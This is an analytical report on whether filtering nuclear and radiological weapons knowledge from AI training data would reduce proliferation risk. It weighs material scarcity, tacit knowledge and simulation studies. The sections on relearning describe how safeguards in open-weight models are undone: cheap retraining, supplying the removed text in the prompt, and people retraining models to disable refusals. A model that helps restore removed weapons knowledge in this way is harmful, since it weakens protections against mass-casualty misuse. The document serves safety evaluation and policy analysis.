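A state cannot build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, which it can get by enriching uranium or by separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that this work needs large plants or produces emissions that outsiders can detect. Weaponisation is harder to observe because it can take place in small laboratories or at scattered sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and national intelligence services have therefore concentrated on the production of material.

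Other governments do not always notice a secret nuclear programme in time. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's weapons programme until 1991, and Iran's undeclared facilities became known only in 2002. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, but the IAEA was still accounting for the old government's uranium in September 2026. That month it reported 73 tons at a secret site, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026). Most of the uranium was in fuel rods, which are made for reactors rather than weapons.

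Acquiring the material gives outsiders their best warning that a state is building a weapon. US estimates for Iran were that weaponisation would take much longer than enrichment, so most of the remaining time was in the stage that outsiders see least. Suppose a model shortened weaponisation from twelve months to nine. The state might have succeeded anyway, but other governments would lose three months in which to negotiate or intervene. The formula for the benefit of removal counts only success and failure, so it omits this loss.

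### World stocks and reported trafficking

The world has a lot of fissile material. IPFM estimates the total at about 1,810 metric tons at the beginning of 2025:

| Material | World stock (tons) | In weapons or available for them | Under international safeguards or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 1,240 | 1,100 | About 8 |
| Separated plutonium | 570 | 140 | 165 |

Less than a tenth of the total is under international safeguards or monitoring. States without nuclear weapons hold only about 4 tons of the uranium and 47 tons of the plutonium, all of it under safeguards. Nearly everything else belongs to nuclear-armed states, so keeping it from terrorists depends mostly on those states' own guards and inventories. India and Pakistan are still producing material for weapons, and Israel is believed to be.

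Authorities have seized little of this material from smugglers. The IAEA collects reports from 145 countries about nuclear and other radioactive material outside official control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, 359 of them probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Only 14 percent of all incidents involved nuclear material, a category that includes uranium that can't be used directly in a weapon. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved grams, and the last one involving kilograms was in 1994. IAEA (2018) listed 12 confirmed trafficking-related incidents with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium between 1993 and 2017.

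Countries reported 147 incidents involving nuclear or other radioactive material for 2024, of which three were probably related to trafficking or malicious use (IAEA, 2025). The total rose to 236 in 2025, but the agency attributes the increase to late reports of earlier incidents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

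Many sellers have nothing a bomb-maker could use. The Jerusalem Post's *Georgia arrests man for attempting sale of uranium-238 to foreign national* describes an October 2026 case in which the price was $700,000. Uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, is not fissile. Other sellers have passed off non-radioactive material as nuclear material.

These figures suggest that a group's chance of getting enough material, *m* in the formula, is very small. They cannot show how small, because nobody knows how many groups have tried, and a successful sale would probably not appear in the database. The IAEA also noted in 2018 that some of the seized material might have been samples from larger stocks.

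The documented thefts do suggest that *m* depends on insiders. NTI (2026), a nuclear security nonprofit, reports that insiders such as employees, contractors or guards played a part in nearly all known cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. Only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require staff at those facilities to report suspicious behaviour. A thief with legitimate access does not need to know weapons physics to steal material, so removing that knowledge from a model would change *m* little.

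### What the first bomb-builders underestimated

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs also expected material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work the physicists had underestimated. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi told this story in The Independent in 1995 to illustrate how much weapons work depends on tacit knowledge.

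In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on historical records and the recollections of weapons designers to argue that nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented" if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one. People who later wanted them would have documents to work from, but would have to rediscover much of the skill.

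If building a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, then knowledge is a serious obstacle even for someone with plenty of material. But filtering documents does not affect tacit knowledge, so this argument weakens the claim that only material matters without making removal look much more useful.

How much a model could help with tacit knowledge depends on why that knowledge is missing from documents. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the two researchers' definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If it cannot be put into words, a language model can neither learn it from text nor teach it. If it could have been written down but never was, a capable model might work some of it out from related engineering, or help a user find out why something had failed. Deleting weapons documents would do little to prevent that, because the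 model would be drawing on other subjects.

The historical argument has limits. Los Alamos was building a bomb for the first time, without modern computers, and later builders at least knew that it could be done. Weapons designers may also tend to think that nobody could replace them. The inexperienced physicists of the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible design, though they never had to build it.

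Design is also only one of many requirements for a nuclear weapon. Dennis's list in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* includes fissile material, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A model might do part of the specialists' work, but it could not supply the material, the money or the site.

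### Whether AI can replace missing experts

Allison and Herzog think that language models may soon provide expertise that a state would otherwise need skilled staff for, including expertise in hiding a weapons programme. They point out that companies want models that are good at mathematics, coding and science in general because customers pay for that, and that some of the resulting ability is useful to a weapons programme even if nobody builds the model for that purpose. A state would also have people who already know how to use these tools. They compare these people to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of its military drone operations.

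Montgomery is more sceptical in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, a 2025 essay that Allison and Herzog answer directly. The essay divides the spread of a technology into four stages, in which new users get access to it, use it, fit it into their existing systems, and then face other states' countermeasures. Getting access is often the easy part. A country may lack the trained people, industry or organisation to use what it has obtained, and foreign governments respond with export controls, sabotage and better monitoring. Montgomery expects emerging technologies to have a small net effect on proliferation.

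Montgomery's main example is the network of A. Q. Khan, who stole plans for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a European company. Khan used them in Pakistan and later supplied technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that the stolen knowledge slowed these programmes down. The plans were incomplete and did not explain the engineers' choices, and the company had already abandoned the design. Pakistan took about six years to complete its centrifuge, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. The network's customers also used the same parts, so Western intelligence services learned what to look for.

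The example shows that plans can be a poor substitute for an industrial base, but it is weaker evidence that the plans didn't help. Part of the difference between six years and two comes from comparing a complicated machine with simpler ones, and Iran eventually learned to enrich uranium on a large scale. North Korea chose a better design and began making the parts itself, although its first nuclear test used plutonium.

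Unlike a stolen blueprint, a language model can also answer questions. Khan's customers could not ask the original engineers why they had chosen a certain dimension. A model could suggest reasons and adapt the design to what local factories could make. That would address one of Montgomery's barriers but leave others, such as weak industry and bad management, largely in place. Montgomery mostly discusses using AI to find secret facilities and says little about a model that acts as an engineering adviser. Neither side offers an example of a state that used a language model in a weapons programme.

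### Allison and Herzog's simulations

To explore what might happen, Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of the race between hiding weapons programmes and finding them. It gives each side a score and subtracts one from the other:

relative advantage = evasion − detection

Evasion starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index starts at −30, with detection well ahead. Evasion then grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120. Detection improves in occasional steps because, in Allison and Herzog's account, governments usually upgrade it after a crisis. In the ordinary case, detection rises to 55 after three years and 59 after seven. With large early investments, it reaches 82 after six years.

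The model converts the index into a chance of detection, which is 50 percent or a little more when the two scores are equal and never falls below 10 percent. It also assumes that states start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. If *R* is the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−*R*). The results are:

| How fast evasion initially doubles | Ordinary detection | Large early investments | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Large investments, more states tempted |
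|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| About 2 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the two right-hand columns, the rate of attempts can rise to four times its starting value once evasion is far ahead of detection. Better detection nearly eliminates the risk when evasion improves slowly, but does little to reduce it when evasion improves very fast. In that case, Allison and Herzog recommend paying more attention to controls on the technology, including limits on model weights, and to the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

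Allison and Herzog describe the index as a heuristic for organising thinking, not for predicting anything. They did not measure the 20 or the 50, but chose them to reflect a general view that detection is currently ahead. The index is therefore weak evidence that safer weights would prevent proliferation, though someone in favour of removal might cite it for that.

A rough calculation reproduces the basic results. While detection leads, almost no programme escapes. Soon after evasion takes the lead, about 90 percent do, because the chance of detection has fallen to its 10 percent minimum. So:

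expected undetected attempts ≈ 0.05 × 0.9 × years in which evasion leads

With ordinary detection and a constant rate of attempts, evasion leads for about 3.7, 5.6 and 8.9 of the ten years in the three scenarios. These durations give 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40, almost the same as the full simulation's 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40. The simulation's results therefore depend mostly on how many years remain after evasion overtakes detection, and the chosen inputs determine when that happens. If detection had started at 80 with the same ordinary upgrades, evasion would not catch up within ten years in the slowest scenario, and the 16 percent risk would almost disappear.

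Some of Allison and Herzog's inputs are better supported than others. They base the rate of attempts, about 0.06 a year, on two secret programmes that began after 1991 and came to light by 2024. Their estimate of how fast evasion improves is weaker because it rests partly on the pace of computer chips and AI models, and an AI model's progress at coding does not make an enrichment plant easier to hide at the same rate.

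They also tested other values, and the order of the three scenarios stayed the same. Small changes to the starting gap made little difference. Under their equations, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent in the fastest scenarios would lower the expected number by about 6 percent, not halve the risk as they claim, because the share of programmes that escape would fall only from 90 to 85 percent.

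The model cannot show whether material or knowledge is the obstacle, because the answer is one of its assumptions. It represents limits on producing material only through the ceiling of 120, which Allison and Herzog call a stylised proxy. No simulated state fails to make enough material, and none gets an AI model from which a developer has removed weapons knowledge.

### Comparing the actors

The formula for the benefit of removal at least keeps material and knowledge apart. Leaving out the harm *H* for now, the benefit is the amount by which removal lowers the chance of a working bomb per attempt. Suppose that removal cuts the chance of success by one percentage point for anyone who has the material. Suppose also that a terrorist group obtains material once in a thousand attempts and a state half the time. All these numbers are invented:

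terrorist group: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

state: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

On these figures, removal does 500 times as much good per attempt against a state as against a terrorist group, so groups would have to make 500 attempts for each attempt by a state before the totals were equal. The gap narrows once *H* is included, because a terrorist group would probably want to use its bomb, while no state has used one in war since 1945. If a state's bomb were a hundredth as likely to be used and did the same damage, removal would still do five times as much good per attempt against the state as against the group.

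The assumption that removal would hinder both equally is harder to defend. A capable state has other sources of expertise, so suppose that losing the model's knowledge makes a difference to only one such state in a hundred. The average cut in its chance of success is then a hundredth of a percentage point. Adding some other actors, again with invented numbers, gives this comparison:

| Actor | Chance of getting material | Cut in chance of success | Benefit per attempt |
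|---|---|---|---|
| Capable state | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Weaker state that relies on public models | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Terrorist group starting without material | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Terrorist group that already has material | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lone attacker | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |

The figure is largest for a terrorist group that already has material, but only one group in a thousand obtains any, so the figure for a group starting without it is very low. Among actors starting without material, removal does most against the weaker state, because it has some chance of making material but fewer experts to fall back on than a stronger state.

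### Whether a state would need a public model

A state that can run an enrichment programme probably doesn't need a chatbot. *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports on a year-long study for the US Defense Department that included a survey of weapons experts, interviews with them and a workshop. The experts thought that capable states would gain most from AI, especially by building their own models and using private or classified data. They thought weaker states and terrorist groups would have to rely on models that anyone can use.

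Bajema and Zarka summarise AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", meaning that AI might help an existing programme work faster but cannot produce fissile material or replace practical experience. Many of the experts also thought that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. These are opinions, since there are few real cases to study, and they date from 2025 or earlier. Bajema and Zarka expect the need for tacit knowledge to fall if models begin to advance science on their own or control capable robots.

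A state that wants secrecy has another reason to avoid a commercial service, because its questions would pass through a foreign company's servers and could become a warning sign, as the shared parts did in Khan's network. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Removing weapons knowledge from a hosted model would therefore do little to hinder states. For open-weight models, the benefit would depend on whether the state could restore the removed knowledge.

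That leaves the weaker state with an open-weight model as the most plausible case in which removal hinders a government. But this state's biggest problem is making the material. In the invented comparison, it succeeds only one time in twenty. Suppose that a general-purpose model raised its chance of making material from 5 to 6 percent, and that a state with material then had an even chance of completing a weapon:

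added chance of a bomb = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

That is ten times the benefit of removing weapons knowledge for the same state, so a slight improvement in production could outweigh the filter's entire benefit.

### Why a weapons filter would miss help with enrichment

A commentary from the European Leadership Network (2024), a security think tank, warned that AI could help people who lack the knowledge to produce fissile material. That risk is a reason for developers to delete that knowledge too. A filter could remove documents on enrichment technology, much of which US law already treats as secret, and this might deprive a weaker state of some useful details.

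The history of Khan's network suggests that detailed documents are not enough. His customers had plans and parts but still struggled because they lacked trained people and suitable industry. An enrichment plant is a large industrial project that depends on precision manufacturing, materials, electronics, quality control and good management. A model that helped with these would use the same skills it uses to help with a car factory or a chemical plant.

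A nuclear weapons filter does not remove those skills. Even deleting a module for all of nuclear physics, as Roland and colleagues did, would leave most of them in the model, because a model learns mechanical and electrical engineering from other texts. A developer that also tried to remove them would lose many of its ordinary customers. Allison and Herzog's point about commercial incentives applies to these skills too, since companies are working to make their models better at engineering, and each improvement is available to anyone who runs the model.

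General skill does not remove the physical obstacles. A state still has to obtain equipment and operate a plant that other governments may detect. Montgomery notes that a building full of centrifuges gives off the same heat however the parts were made. Export controls and inspections target the equipment and the plant, whether the engineering advice came from a person or a model.

For developers, this makes the decision to release a very capable open-weight model more important than the choice of which nuclear documents to filter out of its training data. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argued in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. Even without weapons knowledge, a very capable open-weight model gives a weaker state skilled engineering help, which such a state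 needs most for production.

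## Whether a capable model can regain what was removed

Filtering out weapons knowledge would hinder a state with an open-weight model only until the model regained that knowledge. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model on new text or connect it to a search engine, and a capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the physics it retains. The main experiments on retraining and lookup used models that lacked certain biological or medical knowledge, and none tested nuclear knowledge.

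### Retraining a filtered model

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained one model with 6.9 billion weights on unfiltered text and others on text passed through their biology filter. The strictest version of the filter used no classifier and deleted every document with two or more suspect terms, about 8 percent of the main training set.

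The researchers scored the models on the biology questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest answer would get 46 percent of these four-option questions right, so the researchers dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the options and measured the probability each model gave each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

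The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by retraining them on about 24,000 biology documents. This took two passes through the documents, totaling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the retraining more than ten times as well as models protected by the best post-training methods.

The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal activity when the forbidden subject comes up. Before any retraining, it worked about as well as filtering. But it soon failed even when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so an attacker could undo it without any biology text. Retraining on the same articles did not restore the filtered models' knowledge. Rathi and Radford found a similar advantage with medical knowledge, where token filtering was ten times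 more resistant to retraining than a leading unlearning method.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that retraining a model for ten thousand steps would take about ten hours on one high-end chip and cost less than $100. In their own experiment, they left viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences. Retraining restored the lost ability for about $80 at most. The cost rose with model size, but their largest model had only 3 billion weights. A much larger model would presumably cost more to retrain, though probably not enough to deter a state.

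It is also unclear why the filtered models resisted. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the same models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse. They argue that missing information may therefore not explain the resistance. Given these results, a developer cannot treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

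### Making relearning harder

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by also training models against the unwanted knowledge. They first deleted the fifth of the training text that was most medical. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the deleted documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. Finally, they retrained each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

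| Model size (weights) | Tokens to relearn after filtering alone | Tokens to relearn after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

The ratio grows with model size, which is encouraging because the models developers release are usually much larger than these. But the absolute amounts are tiny. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, the largest filtered model needed about 75,000 words, the length of one book. Suppression raised that to about twenty books. It also caused some loss of knowledge in biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, though far less than in medicine.

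Filtering withstood hundreds of millions of tokens of further training in O'Brien and colleagues' study, but only a hundred thousand in Glarou and Jaggi's. The models differed in size, but the two teams also measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical prose, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it could answer questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. A weapons designer needs the facts, so the medical figures may make relearning weapons knowledge look easier than it would be.

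### Where the retraining text would come from

In all these experiments, the researchers already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting it may be an attacker's main difficulty, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

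How hard it is to restore nuclear weapons knowledge by retraining a model depends on whether the text is public. Someone can collect published physics papers, although choosing the useful ones takes expertise. Retraining on a secret document requires having the document, and someone who has it can already read it, so retraining adds only the model's help in understanding and applying it. A state with its own weapons research could restore a great deal of knowledge this way, but its scientists would already have much of it.

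Retraining also takes some technical skill, which many would-be attackers lack. But only one person needs that skill, because a retrained model is as easy to share as the original. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, though teaching a model a missing subject takes more work than stopping it from refusing.

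### Looking the material up

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and use a scientific text.

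Circuit breaking worked better here, because it disrupts how a model handles a subject even when the facts are in the prompt. Combining it with filtering therefore made up for some of each method's weaknesses. But no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text in the prompt.

The experiment supplied the right passage, which a real user would have to find. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than non-experts at searching for answers in their own field. The same may be true of models, but the researchers knew of no direct test on large ones. A model without weapons knowledge might choose poor search terms, or trust a document that an expert would recognise as wrong. Filtering could then make the model less helpful even if everything it needed was online.

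O'Brien and colleagues suggest that giving a model a search tool adds little danger, because anyone who can do so can also use the tool directly. This argument was more convincing when models mostly answered one question at a time. Developers now build agents that can search, read and calculate for hours, and a non-expert could not easily do the same work with a search engine. But the value of removal depends on how much less a filtered agent could do than an unfiltered one with the same tools.

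A filtered model with search access can look up a physics textbook, a declassified history or a government report and use it in its answer. Removal makes no difference for documents that have never left a government's secure files, because an unfiltered model never learned from them and a filtered model cannot look them up.

Removal could matter for text that was online when a developer collected its training data but has since disappeared. The US government's site of captured Iraqi documents closed years before developers began to train large language models, but a similar mistake today could leave some of the text in a model's weights after the page was taken down. A filtered model would lack that text, and a web search would not find it unless copies had spread elsewhere.

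A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also control what the model looks up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connecting the filtered model to it only for trusted users. A reactor engineer could then get full answers from the same model everyone else uses, without a second training run or a removable module. This does not work for an open-weight model, because users can connect it to any source.

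### Working it out from general physics

Knowledge that a model can derive may be the hardest to keep out. Nuclear weapons design rests on general physics, mathematics and computer simulation, which developers want models to master because scientists, engineers and students use them. A model good enough at them might reconstruct a result that a filter had deleted, much as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a design without access to secrets.

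Models can also learn from very little text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. Whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data is an open question, according to Casper and colleagues. They also conclude from existing studies that filtering out a whole scientific field gives more lasting protection than filtering out a niche topic. Nuclear weapons are a niche topic in a field that developers want to keep, which suggests that the protection from a narrow weapons filter would not last well.

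A recent test gives a clearer idea of how far a leading model can get by calculation. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in subjects ranging from fluid flow to gravity. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with a search engine and programming tools, solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3. Several of its answers looked wrong until the specialists found errors in their own solutions.

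Without web access, Astra still solved 46 problems. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, so Chandra and colleagues concluded that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. One problem used notation that a human could understand only by reading the paper it came from.

This makes the result less worrying for supporters of removal, because a filter can prevent a model from memorising papers. If a filter had removed all the papers on one of these subjects, Astra might have failed the problems on that subject when it could not search the web. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which someone applies known techniques to a new case. The test shows that a model can carry out a long calculation with methods it knows or can look up, but not that it could reinvent a method after a developer had removed every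 description of it.

Many methods in nuclear physics are public, and a filter aimed only at weapons would leave most of them in place. Facts that a model could work out from those methods are therefore poor candidates for removal. Removal makes more sense for facts that depend on unpublished methods, at least until models can invent such methods themselves.

Derivation matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can monitor and block answers only when the model runs on its own servers. The two open-weight models in the test did much worse than Astra. With web access, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 problems and GLM-5.3 solved 21. But the gap nearly disappears on easier material. In updated results for *Physics* (2025), a test of university-level problems, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4 percent. Anyone can already download a model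 that is good at university physics, and developers cannot remove that ability from downloaded copies.

### From calculation to engineering

Designing a weapon requires much more than the ability to score well on TheoPhysEval. Each problem states what to calculate and has a single answer that an examiner can check. A weapons designer would have to decide which calculations matter and then check whether the results describe real materials and devices. Chandra and colleagues say that current agents are poor at choosing problems and at changing direction when one proves too hard, though they base this on their own experience and have not measured it.

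*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to real research. Its 56 tasks came from 42 physicists, who based them on their own projects. Each project had originally taken at least two weeks. An agent had to read the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27.4 percent of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2 percent.

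On the numerical results alone, Opus 5.5 passed 45.8 percent of its attempts and Astra passed 39.3 percent. Although none of the tasks involved weapons, these pass rates are a better guide to what the models could contribute to a technical project, because an attacker would not care whether a model could write a publishable paper.

The researchers found that Astra rarely failed because it lacked the necessary physics. Its reasoning was not rigorous enough in 48 percent of the failures, and in 34 percent it showed poor intuition, for instance about which source of error mattered most. In one typical mistake, Astra checked its result with a method that relied on the same false assumption as the result.

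That mistake would be especially serious for a secret weapons programme, which has few chances to check its work by experiment. Opus 5.5 passed 44.6 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but the researchers had reference answers they could use to identify the successful attempts. A group with no experimental data could end up with three plausible designs and no way to choose between them.

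Weak reasoning makes both filtered and unfiltered models less dangerous, but it doesn't make removal more useful, because deleting knowledge protects nobody if the model would have used it incorrectly anyway. This weakness may not last long. Three successive versions of OpenAI's Sol model, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1, passed 7.1, 14.3 and 19.6 percent of their attempts, respectively.

Better reasoning would not replace every experiment. Simulations depend on measurements of how real materials behave, and some of those measurements exist only because a government spent years collecting them. If those measurements are secret, a model can estimate the missing values, but its user may not be able to tell how far off the estimates are.

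### Which knowledge removal can protect

Removal is therefore most useful for rare, specific facts that an attacker can neither find easily nor derive. The result of a secret experiment might qualify, as might a record of which approaches had failed. Other kinds of nuclear knowledge are easier to regain or were never in the model:

| Kind of knowledge | How an attacker could regain it | Whether removal would last |
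|---|---|---|
| General physics and engineering | No need, since developers leave it in | Does not apply |
| Published facts about weapons | Lookup or retraining | Hardly at all |
| Results that follow from public methods | Calculation by a capable model | Less and less as models improve |
| Leaked details that are still online | Lookup, if the attacker can find and recognise them | Partly |
| Leaked details that have disappeared and that nobody can derive | Only from someone who has a copy | Yes |
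| Secrets that never leaked, and tacit knowledge | Not from the model, which never had them | Nothing to remove |

Nobody has published an estimate of how much training text falls into the fifth row. The invented audit described earlier found an estimated 50 sensitive documents in a training set. Suppose that 40 of them are still easy to find online, and that a capable model could work out the important contents of half of the other ten, leaving five. If a model had retained something useful from only one of those, removal would protect the contents of one document.

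The last step in that calculation is a problem for removal in general. A model easily learns a fact that appears on a hundred websites, but an attacker can also look it up. If the fact appears on only one obscure page, it is hard to look up, but a model that saw it once may not have retained it. Removal helps most with facts that appear often enough for a model to learn them but not where an attacker would easily find them.

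Roland and colleagues explained that removal affected their larger models more because larger models may retain more of these facts. But larger models are also usually better at reasoning, so they could derive more of what a developer had deleted. It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger for nuclear knowledge.

A single document could still be worth removing if it contained the one detail that a group with stolen fissile material needed. But the developer would have to identify that document first, or else delete a module for all of nuclear physics in the hope of removing the detail with it.

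Government experts could measure how much of a filter's benefit lasts by giving a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same search tools and the same time to calculate. They could then retrain both models on public text and repeat the test. If the filtered model performed as well as the unfiltered one, an attacker with the same resources could probably make up for the filter too.

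## Radiological dispersal devices

The main reasons to think that removing nuclear weapons knowledge would achieve little are the secrecy of the knowledge and the scarcity of the materials. Neither is much of an obstacle to a radiological dispersal device, which uses radioactive material with ordinary civilian uses and physics that universities teach openly. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological threats in one research category, but whether removal is worthwhile has to be judged separately for each.

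### Where the obstacles lie

US regulators administer more than 22,000 licences for radioactive materials, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Hospitals use the materials to diagnose and treat illness, and companies use them to sterilise equipment and inspect welds. The vast majority would be useless in a dirty bomb. The NRC's *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit* describes a national registry for the more hazardous ones. In 2020 the registry listed more than 77,000 radioactive sources (the pieces of radioactive material inside medical and industrial devices). The number of sources in the two most hazardous categories had grown by about 30 percent in twelve years, according to the National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021).

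Getting the material is still the hardest part. *Dirty Bombs*, a background article from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that building one requires little more expertise than building a conventional bomb. Physics Today reports that 60 percent of the 4,626 incidents in the IAEA's database involved non-nuclear radioactive material, about four times the share that involved nuclear material. The American Nuclear Society reports that 730 of the incidents were thefts or attempted thefts. The IAEA has confirmed a link to trafficking in only about 4 percent of thefts, so many thieves may have wanted the equipment rather than the radioactive material inside it. The chance of obtaining material, *m* in the formula for the benefit of removal, is therefore much higher than for fissile material, but well below certainty.

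Some information about radioactive sources is secret, mostly information about their security. The national registry, for example, is not public. A model that was not trained on the registry cannot reveal where the sources are, so its developer has nothing to remove. Restricted Data covers nuclear weapons and the production of material for them, but not the radiation physics in a radiographer's textbook, so a model will have learned a great deal of that physics.

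Still, attacks have been rare. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of plots by non-state groups and individuals, which lists 42 radiological plots apparently intended to release material. Three of them led to a release. The worst caused 50 casualties.

States may be interested too. In November 2026, CNN reported US intelligence that Iran was developing plans to attack officials in Washington with a dirty bomb or a chemical weapon. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran potentially planning 'dirty bomb' attack in DC, US intelligence suggests*, CNN's sources described the planning as giving Iran more options, not as a sign of an imminent attack, and the White House said there were no credible threats to the homeland. A state with a nuclear programme already has people who understand radiation, so removing the knowledge from a chatbot would not affect such a plan.

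### How much harm a device would do

The NRC expects contamination, fear and clean-up costs to be the main effects of a dirty bomb. Two studies by Sandia National Laboratories, released in 2017 and 2018, put numbers on this. GAO used them in a 2019 report on the security of radioactive material, and later GAO slides give these estimates:

| | Large device | Considerably smaller device |
|---|---|---|
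| Immediate deaths from radiation | 0 | 0 |
| People evacuated | 195,000 | 102,000 |
| Deaths from the evacuation | 1,500 | 800 |
| Social and economic costs | $30 billion | $24 billion |

In both cases, about eight of every thousand evacuees die. Nearly all the expected deaths therefore depend on how many people leave and how dangerous leaving is, which both depend partly on what officials and the public do. The NRC's staff rejected GAO's conclusions, saying that GAO had relied on "faulty assumptions" about the risk and consequences of an attack and had ignored the ability of federal, state and local agencies to respond.

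A 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia shows that a single radioactive source can disrupt a city while killing few people. An abandoned radiotherapy source contaminated part of the city. Four people died, about 250 others had radioactive material on or in their bodies, and officials checked more than 100,000 people for contamination. The city also had to demolish houses and dispose of thousands of cubic metres of waste. The accident is not a close model for a dirty bomb, because nobody recognised the danger for about two weeks and some people handled the material at home. After an explosion, emergency workers with detectors would probably identify the radiation much sooner.

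According to GAO, a 2019 accident involving a small quantity of radioactive material at a hospital cost $150 million for that building alone.

These figures change the earlier comparison between nuclear and radiological knowledge. The hypothetical dirty bomb in that comparison killed ten people, so removing the knowledge saved only a twentieth of a life per attempt. If the device instead led to 1,500 deaths in an evacuation, removal would save 7.5 lives per attempt, fifteen times as many as in the nuclear example, and avoid an average of $150 million in damage. The example assumes that one attacker in ten gets the material, which is probably much too high for a large device, but it shows how much the result depends on whether *H*, the harm, includes the evacuation.

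The size of the loss also affects whether AI developers should worry. A $30 billion loss is well below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's criteria for tracked categories, but it is thirty times the $1 billion in the company's 2026 legal framework.

### How Amazon and Nemesys tested for uplift

Until recently, tests of AI models provided little evidence about radiological threats. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), experts scored the model's answers to 120 prompts, all about biology. Amazon judged from this and other tests that the model was below the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a whole.

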